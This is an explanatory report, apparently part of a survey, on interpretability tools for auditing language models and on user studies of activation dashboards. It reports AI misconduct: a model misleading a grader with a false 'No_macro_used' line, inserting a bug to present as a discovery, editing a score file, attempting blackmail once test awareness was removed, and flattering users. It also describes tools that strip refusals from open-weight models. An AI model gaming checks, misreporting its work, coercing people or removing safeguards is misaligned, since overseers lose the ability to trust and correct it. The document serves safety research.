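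Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret, while a fault that develops over the whole of training could be spread more widely. This should favour tools that read the internals, so their weak results here are harder to dismiss. On the hardest group of models, however, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

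### From an activation to a sentence and back

A list of features still needs someone to interpret it. The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces a few short paragraphs instead. It uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, processes some text. The researchers take one activation from one of its layers, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
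2. The verbaliser receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, in fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation.
4. The researchers measure the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. They train the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that made it small.

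If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor would score 0 if it ignored the description and always returned the mean, and 1 if it produced perfect copies. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they failed to recover between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation from the descriptions, and that missing part could include a hidden fault.

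The score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, and in some early experiments the text did turn to gibberish while the score improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point in the text. They accept that this builds unknown biases into the descriptions. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

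The descriptions contain some false claims. One NLA falsely described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a particular historical chronicle. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, it might infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain.

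An NLA can steer a model as well as describe it. When asked to complete a couplet about a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to replace every reference to the rabbit with a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, although some of the lines were garbled. This method is cruder than the steering in the emotion experiments, but it lets someone with the model's weights write the desired change in plain English, without first collecting two sets of contrasting examples. The researchers released their training code and finished NLAs for several open models, so anyone can use NLAs to describe or steer a model.

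### Reading the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden objective. This time they trained the NLA on generic text without any of the fake Oxford documents, and the auditing agent could not search the model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

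In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found that the NLA's descriptions of the reply mentioned "known reward model biases". This comes close to what advocates of internal audits hope for, since the activations revealed a motive that was not evident from the conversation. The tool helped the agent find what connected the model's odd habits, but did not help it find more of them.

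Three features of the test made it easier for the agents to succeed. The researchers took activations from the layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The researchers made the verbaliser from a copy of the faulty model, as a real auditor would, so it had the same secret knowledge in its weights, and its output may partly have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. They also made a defensible change to the grading rules, giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules had undervalued. Even so, the agents failed in about six runs out of seven.

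When agents could search the text from the model's first stage of training, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA distracted them more than it helped. A developer that can search its training data may sometimes learn more from the data than from the model's activations.

### What the tools found in Claude before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The clearest success was with an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions of the model's activations kept referring to a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and even before the question mentioned vodka. This suggested faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original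 language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them, a result that anyone with the data could confirm.

Reading a model's internal states can also rule out an accusation of deception. In a second case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before the calculator returned anything, and this was supported by another method, which traces the features that contribute to an answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

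The Mythos Preview case, which Anthropic also described in the model's system card (the safety report released with it), looks worse. In a training task, the model had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. The NLA described the model as reasoning about a grader and using the line to mislead it, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Anyone who read the script could have caught the macro. The NLA added a motive, which is valuable but is also the hardest kind of claim to verify.

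### Unspoken awareness of a test

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good behaviour doesn't show what it will do in real use. Recent models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, and researchers can count how often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unstated awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had another model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation.

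The descriptions showed awareness in 16% of cases on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote about it. Anthropic reports that the figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% in a sample of real conversations on Claude's website. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and the model showed no awareness in its writing on 7 of those 10.

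These rates depend on an arbitrary rule that counts a response as aware if the judge flags just one of its 50 descriptions. Even a judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would mark about 5% of responses as aware. The descriptions also sometimes named SWE-bench itself, which may mean only that the model recognised a familiar format.

The researchers could not check the readings against the model's true belief, so they tested whether the readings moved in the right direction. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being under test raised or lowered the rate of detected awareness accordingly on all six tests they tried. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests left the rate the same or lower on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The method can therefore compare one test with another, but a rate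 of 16% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 16% of the time. The method can also undercount: in a version of the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, because the randomly chosen tokens mostly fell outside the relevant sentences.

None of this established whether unspoken awareness changes what a model does. To test that, researchers had to remove the awareness, which they did with another tool.

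### The J-lens and the global workspace

The tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from a study that Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. A small change to an activation in a middle layer changes the final layer too. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final layer responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers computed it for 1,000 texts and averaged the results, so that what remained was the model's general tendency and not its use of a concept in one particular text:

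J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in middle activation)

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply W, the table that the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for words:

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The J-lens needs only one fixed table per layer, so it uses far less compute than an NLA and leaves less room for made-up content. But it produces only single tokens, does not show how they relate, and sometimes gives lists that nobody can interpret.

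The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions picked out by the J-lens play a similar role in Claude, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Claude used these directions to report on its own state and to reason in several steps. When the researchers suppressed them, it "still interacted normally", in Anthropic's words, but lost its higher-order abilities.

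This suggests that deliberate scheming would have to pass through the workspace, a part of the model that auditors can read as words. But Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic processing can bypass the workspace, and they warn that sufficiently practised misconduct might do the same.

Researchers applied the J-lens to transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model had failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" before it had written anything about deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

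Such words are easy to over-interpret. Opus 4.6 once replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without mentioning it, much as it had with 491 and 492. The J-lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" just afterwards. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the instructions, which had described the tool's output as private, but anyone who saw only those two words might conclude that the model was plotting.

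#### Removing the awareness

Gurnee and colleagues then ran the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5. Before the model wrote anything, the reading included "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". They removed the directions for about 30 words related to artificial situations and compared 180 runs with and without the change.

| | Unchanged | Awareness removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
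| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the altered runs the model still refused, and gave ethical reasons for doing so. But a tester who saw only the 180 ordinary runs would have recorded no attempts at blackmail. This is good evidence that access to activations can uncover a risk that a behavioural test misses. The same operation would help someone who wanted a less cautious model. But it requires access to the weights, and it raised the rate of blackmail to only 7%, compared with 72% when Sofroniew and colleagues added desperation.

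#### Faults the researchers already knew about

The J-lens also produced signs of planted faults. In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of replies, even to a question such as 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version without the objective. A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and developed broader misconduct as a result. On ordinary coding requests, its lens readings contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while those of an untouched version contained almost none. Safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it. The signal was absent on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who asked only general questions would have missed it.

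In both cases the researchers knew which words to count and had a clean version for comparison. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and might well have ignored them.

Another experiment examined objections that the model doesn't voice. The researchers wrote the opening of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the reading of the model's activations, though the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. Its written answer would have misled an interviewer about its earlier preference, but the activations still showed a trace of the conflict.

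Developers can also change what the lens measures through training. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with principles from Anthropic's description of Claude's character. In later tests without interruptions, the model's score for dishonesty about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens's readings. Removing the directions for these words raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement on this test depended on them. In a second test of deception, removing them undid only part of the improvement. An auditor should therefore not treat "honestly" in a reading as proof of honesty without a similar check.

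### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A simpler alternative to all these tools is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning it had become a poorer guide to what the model is doing and why.

As written reasoning becomes less informative, evidence from the activations becomes more valuable, because it doesn't depend on the model writing down its reasons. Someone reading only the text would have missed Mythos Preview's apparent attempt to mislead a grader and Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of tests. A developer whose model stops explaining itself can still examine the activations, but an outsider who has only the text loses evidence and can't replace it unless the developer or the law grants access.

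Internal tools are not yet ready to replace written reasoning. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents that work for hours produce far longer ones. The J-lens and probes take little enough compute to run continuously, but a probe can respond to a shortcut instead of its target, and the J-lens's word lists usually make sense only alongside the surrounding text. Auditors have so far relied on that text to catch the tools' mistakes, and catching them will be harder if the text explains less.

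### Developers as their own auditors

Anthropic built the NLAs and the J-lens, chose the cases, and tested both tools on its own Claude models. It has tried to measure how good its audits are. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and the experiments with penalised confessions suggest that concealment is what makes an audit hard.

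Few outside checks exist. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment tests on each other's public models, so at least neither company was testing only its own models. For the workspace study, Anthropic invited experts to respond and published their views in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory on which the study draws. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the study was still changing, partly in response. The commentary is useful criticism, but it did not involve repeating the experiments.

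Replication has begun on a small scale. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article on the company's site for sharing open models, reproduces an example of the J-lens on one of those models. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their auditing agent, so anyone with enough computing power can test a new tool on the same faults. Outsiders cannot do this for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview because only Anthropic can provide those models' activations. They would need the activations to confirm that a model showed unspoken awareness in 16% of coding tests, or that it meant to mislead a grader.

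## Steering outside the laboratory, and whether to publish findings

More than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, have published versions altered to refuse fewer requests. Interpretability research on how models refuse contributed to this practice. These altered models are therefore the best place to look for cases where people used knowledge of a model's internals against a safeguard, and to examine whether they could have done so without that knowledge.

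### Models altered to refuse less

Three studies have counted the altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to identify them from each model's description and the models and datasets it was built from. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for terms that suggest alteration, such as "role-play", so its count may include ordinary models for writing fiction. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, had GPT-5 sort the results of a keyword search, but nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand.

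| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Models, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories, usually one model each | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |

Most of these models are copies. After one person alters a model, others compress it to run on an ordinary computer and upload it again. According to 10a Labs, this happens about 2.4 times per original. The alteration is permanent, so people who download a copy don't need to know anything about activations. Released models are also hard to recall. One account that had uploaded 936 copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but its models still circulate.

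Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads don't equal users, since the same person may download a model several times. The download totals in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are less useful here because they include unaltered models, such as the original Mistral 7B, which had 20 million downloads.

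The alterations work as intended. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that altered models had almost no guardrails left in the pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the number of new altered models a month, including copies, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Growth had slowed by August 2025, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models to alter. In late 2025, a free tool was released that automates the method based on refusal research. Excluding copies, 10a Labs found about 89 new altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. An NPR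 report, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), puts the number of models altered by this method on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. They now outnumber models altered in other ways, according to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

### Did knowledge of internals make the difference?

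People could already remove safeguards by retraining a model. By mid-2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had identified 1,620 models modified this way and 548 modified with the internals-based method. The researchers tested 12 of each with 55 harmful prompts. The retrained models answered 77.6% of the prompts, compared with 20.6% for the original models, and the others answered 68.0%, up from 12.5%. The two methods therefore raised the rate by almost the same amount. Sokhansanj also cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights by retraining it for under $200.

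These people could already alter models without refusal research, but the research helped make the alteration quick and easy to repeat once someone had automated it. 10a Labs found that users of the tool published an average of 4.6 altered models each, compared with 2.1 for people who used the main retraining method. The number of accounts producing originals grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. In November 2025, 132 of about 238 new originals came from the tool. The other 106 still exceeded the earlier monthly average, so the tool seems to have added to the supply instead of just replacing older methods.

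Whether the extra supply led to more use is less clear. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended altered models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month in late 2025, but the rise accelerated in mid-2025, before the tool existed. The acceleration coincided with improvements to a service that makes models easy to install at home. One family of models, in circulation before the tool appeared, powered 30% of the applications. On this evidence, use depended more on how easily people could run an altered model than on how many altered models existed.

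Much of the use of uncensored models also falls outside what a counter-terrorism benchmark measures. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* confirmed that 52 websites ran on models it had classed as uncensored. Of these, 37 offered sexual or similar role-play and 10 offered hacking or malicious code.

None of these studies could show what people do with the models in private. An altered model can run on its owner's computer without an internet connection, and the original developer never learns about it. Michigan Public reports only anecdotes, such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. It also describes legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research. The counts leave out private copies, most other sharing sites and many models whose makers did not describe them as altered.

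That gap matters most for steering meant to influence users. People advertise models that refuse fewer requests, since other people want them. A company that had steered a companion app's model to flatter users more would have no reason to announce it, and could keep the altered model on its own servers. So a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody has done it.

The field evidence also can't establish what people would have done if nobody had published the refusal research. The jump after the tool's release is suggestive, because growth had been slowing. But retraining was also becoming easier. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 451 of the models came from people who used ready-made retraining tools, and someone might have automated retraining just as thoroughly. Total uploads may also have grown much less than originals did. 10a Labs counted 879–1,077 a month at the peak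 in early 2026, not far above the earlier study's 872 for March 2025, though the two studies searched differently.

### When a chatbot's character changed

In the best-known character failures of commercial chatbots, nobody needed to know anything about the model's internals.

| Episode | What changed the character | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's "Sydney" (2023) | A long conversation with a user | A journalist reported it |
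| Copilot's "SupremacyAGI" (2024) | A message that many users copied | Users shared the replies |
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | An update to its training | Users complained |
| Grok's "MechaHitler" (2025) | New written instructions, probably reinforced by attention on X | The posts were public |
| ChatGPT's goblins (2025–26) | A reward used in training | Users and staff complained |

The companies have not publicly reported that an internal monitor raised an alarm in any of these cases. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, two tools that might have helped, did not exist in 2023 or 2024.

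Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had early access to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Understanding AI recounts that over two hours it became increasingly strange, told him that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. This resembles the drift that Lu and colleagues later measured, so a reading along the Assistant Axis might have given a useful warning by falling before the chatbot said anything alarming. But Lu and colleagues did not test GPT-4, which may have behaved differently.

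Copilot changed character after a single message. An activation monitor could in principle have stopped the first threatening reply, but so could an ordinary filter, since the threats were explicit. Users had been finding such messages by trial and error since December 2022, when a prompt that cast ChatGPT as a character without rules began to circulate. According to Understanding AI, the prompt went through at least 13 versions over the following year as OpenAI blocked one after another. Developers eventually defeated most casual attempts, partly by collecting the prompts and training models to resist them, and neither they nor the users needed to read activations.

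The GPT-4o case is a better argument for internal monitoring. In late April 2025, an update made the model flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results on its usual tests had looked good, but those tests did not include a specific check for flattery. Later that year, Anthropic published a sycophancy vector. A developer could run the same prompts before and after an update and compare the readings along that vector. A written test for flattery might have worked too.

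Withdrawing the update did not end the problem. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked GPT-4o about the number pi. Over the next few weeks it convinced him that he had developed a mathematical framework that might break all known encryption. Understanding AI suggests persona drift as a possible explanation but says it is hard to be sure.

Reading Grok's new instructions would have been a more direct check than reading its activations. The instructions told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to keep its posts engaging. Over 16 hours, its pro-Hitler posts drew attention on X, and the bot could read the reactions. It began calling itself MechaHitler in other conversations, which drew more attention. Understanding AI points out that the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change, perhaps because it had no such feedback. But xAI described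 the update as affecting the bot on X, so the website's chatbot may never have received the instructions. An internal monitor might have flagged the change sooner, but someone would still have had to decide that the new character was a fault.

The cause of the 2026 case is well documented. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had rewarded metaphors about creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to replies without that personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it also picked up the habit.

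OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins through complaints, word counts and comparisons of the text its training had rewarded. It doesn't report reading activations. A probe would have helped only if someone had already thought to look for goblins, and then a word search would have been enough. A sparse autoencoder might have shown the habit earlier, though nobody has reported trying this.

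All five faults became known because they were visible in the replies. The list would not include changes too subtle for users to notice, and reading activations should have the greatest advantage in detecting those.

### The argument over publication

Interpretability researchers were already debating whether to publish their findings in 2023, before these studies counted the altered models. They worried mainly that a better understanding of AI would help people build more powerful AI sooner. The forum post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, written by a supporter of the field, argues that researchers should therefore be willing to keep some of their work private. It proposes sharing sensitive results within a network whose members have promised not to use them to advance AI's capabilities, but accepts that secrecy would slow research.

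*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* goes further and concludes that researchers should not publish most good interpretability work. It describes how interpretability research contributed to a new design for language models. According to the post, this design is unlikely to speed up AI much, but the case is evidence that understanding AI systems also helps people improve them. The post suggests learning from how military researchers share results among themselves. The discussion around *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* includes a similar proposal for an encrypted or offline library. It also includes the argument that a tool can do more harm than good when it yields little information, the AI under study is very capable and the security around that AI is weak.

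*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* rejects any general rule and weighs how much each result helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities. A reader replied that the field needs no special caution because interpretability is not especially likely to make AI more capable. The reader added that researchers should still withhold a result if they have a specific reason to fear it, as physicists did with some findings relevant to the atomic bomb. Barez and colleagues go further and see openness as a way to find hidden failures.

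Refusal research gives advocates of restraint a better example than the one they had in 2023, because people have used its findings to remove safeguards. It might even have met the sceptical reader's test, since a researcher who learns how a model refuses can foresee that someone will want to stop it refusing. But if the findings had been kept secret, people could still have removed the safeguards by retraining, with almost the same effect. The developer of the automated tool has a different objection to restrictions. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

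Anthropic published the training code for its natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with the NLAs for open models but not the ones for Claude. It said it wanted to help other researchers develop the method and gain experience with it. Anyone can try the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B in a browser on the website Neuronpedia. Researchers can also send requests from their own programs, by default up to 120 an hour, each covering at most 16 tokens. This limit of 1,920 tokens an hour is enough for small experiments but far too low for monitoring a busy chatbot.

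Within ten days of the release, Neuronpedia's staff had tried NLAs on a new task, describing the features that sparse autoencoders find. They got some passable descriptions but could not explain why the approach worked, and called the exercise "super unscientific". They invited others to study it properly and to design reliability tests that are hard to game. NLA output is sometimes fabricated, so outside testing is one of the main benefits of the release, and researchers could not do it with only Anthropic's account of the method.

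### What publication adds with and without the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can use published code, directions and NLAs directly. These mostly save the attacker time when retraining would achieve the same result. They would help more if steering can slant a model's output in ways that neither prompts nor retraining can.

For this attacker, a convenient tool may matter more than the finding behind it. The research on refusal had been public since 2024, but production jumped only when someone packaged the method so that users didn't need to understand it. Researchers can publish a finding and withhold polished software, which might delay misuse, but not for long if an outsider can write the software.

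An attacker without the weights can't run these methods on the target model, and gains only ideas about what to write in a prompt. Ye and colleagues' role-confusion attack is the clearest example so far. Such an idea can be explained in a few sentences, so withholding the code would do little to stop it from spreading. The attacker could also use published tools to examine a similar open-weight model, but none of the experiments on closed models tested whether this makes attacks more successful than trial and error on the target.

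Developers can also protect open-weight models without relying on secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the pre-training text may prevent misuse more robustly than other safeguards. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous cannot explain it well, even if it doesn't refuse. But filtering offers little protection against flattery or slanted advice, which require no dangerous knowledge. The report describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall, while the models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year.

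## Studies of users: does seeing inside a chatbot help people judge it?

Users and journalists noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Sydney's strange behaviour by reading the chatbots' replies. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have run two experiments to test whether people judge a chatbot better when they can also see readings from its activations. An earlier Harvard project showed people the chatbot's guesses about them.

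### A chart of the chatbot's traits

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a display for people who design their own chatbots. The user writes a system prompt, such as instructions for a supportive companion. The software runs the prompt through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and takes readings along eight trait vectors, which the researchers made with much the same method as Anthropic's persona vectors. Each vector has a trait at either end, such as sycophantic and honest. The 16 traits appear as wedges on a circular chart, with longer wedges for stronger traits. The user sees this forecast before the first message.

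To check the readings, the researchers had another model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The level accounted for 73–90% of the variation in the readings for five of the vectors, including empathy and toxicity, but only 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination. The chart was less reliable for sycophancy and hallucination, two of the three traits the researchers had included for safety.

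Eighty American adults each designed a chatbot companion to give emotional support. They wrote a prompt and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 saw the chart and 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone chatted for up to ten minutes and could change the prompt.

Participants' predictions were wrong for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations more honest, factual, empathetic and encouraging than the readings indicated. They underestimated sycophancy by 0.4 standard deviations and seriousness by 1.8, the largest error.

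However, these errors are gaps between predictions and readings, and nobody rated what the chatbots wrote. The researchers set the top of each scale with prompts meant to express the trait as strongly as possible, whereas a participant who chose a high number may only have meant "quite empathetic". Participants also had to place both ends of a trait on one scale from 0 to 10, which the researchers think may have pushed their predictions towards the extremes. For empathy, predictions and readings had a correlation of 0.68, so participants had a fair idea of which prompts would score higher. Their errors in predicting the readings don't establish that they were poor at predicting how the chatbot would behave.

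The chart changed very little about what people did:

| Average outcome | Definitions only | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Versions of the prompt | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Got the character they wanted (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.042), with an effect size of 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The two groups' final chatbots had similar traits, and people who had seen the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to use it again.

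Even the effect on trust is doubtful. The group with the chart had already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust afterwards was also one of ten questionnaire comparisons. If the chart had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 35% of the time.

If the effect is real, it is not obviously good, because people would be trusting their chatbots more without having improved them. One participant did get a useful warning from the chart. It indicated that the chatbot would not prioritise honesty, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

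### A chart that changes during the conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a larger experiment by the same team, with 246 people and a bigger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers took readings for six traits after every message. All participants completed the first session without a display. In the second, some again had no display, some had a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and some had a live chart with a history of each trait and an alert for the largest swing.

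After each chat, participants rated the chatbot's traits. The researchers calculated the typical gap between these ratings and the average readings over the conversation, with both on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first session, the gap was 0.64 for an ordinary assistant and 0.69 for a chatbot that would play any character. Ten minutes of conversation had not made participants more accurate, since the predictions they made beforehand had been slightly closer to the readings for the system prompt.

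In the second session, people with either chart had smaller gaps than people without one (d = 0.36), and the live chart did better than the fixed one (d = 0.32). Most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot, whose traits varied more. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict a chatbot's behaviour (by 0.41 points out of 7) and more trusting (by 0.27), although their judgements had not improved. The groups with a chart showed no such increase. A display may therefore limit unearned trust, which is more useful than the extra trust reported in the first experiment.

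The problem is that Karny and colleagues scored participants against the same readings that the charts displayed. They reasonably argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer from the live chart, because the task was to judge the whole conversation. But this doesn't show that the readings describe the chatbot's conduct.

One participant ignored the live chart, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy score. The empathy reading had been negative on every turn, so the researchers counted this as a large error, though they accept that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. The chart may have reflected something the participant missed, or it may have been wrong. In another conversation, the empathy reading dropped from slightly positive to −0.65 when the participant changed the subject to retirement savings. That participant did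 find the chatbot uncaring, but the reading may partly track the topic. Independent judges who rated the replies without seeing the readings could help show whether the readings are accurate. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance, and they recommend that future studies do so.

Teaching people how models work has had similarly uncertain results. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets non-experts copy activations from one prompt into another in a web browser and watch the model's prediction change. In a study with 61 people, 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an existing teaching tool. The comparison of what the two groups had learned was inconclusive.

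### The chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed users at Harvard readings from inside a chatbot. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displayed what LLaMa2Chat-13B appeared to infer about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could also change these inferences and have the chatbot answer again.

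The researchers trained probes to identify the kind of user in a conversation, using conversations in which language models played the users. The probes were 94–98% accurate on held-out conversations of the same sort. A second set of probes supplied directions for steering. When the researchers steered the model towards opposite kinds of user, GPT-4 could match each answer to its intended user in 93–100% of cases. Steering sometimes changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

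Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man saw the dashboard classify him as female while the chatbot recommended dresses. The dashboard had his gender wrong but appeared to show accurately how the model was treating him, which a user needs to know to understand a bad answer.

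Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a picture of them or that it was so accurate. Five found it uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Most still wanted to see it, and some said they would rather know about it and be able to correct it. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. When one participant lowered his status, the chatbot shortened a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male.

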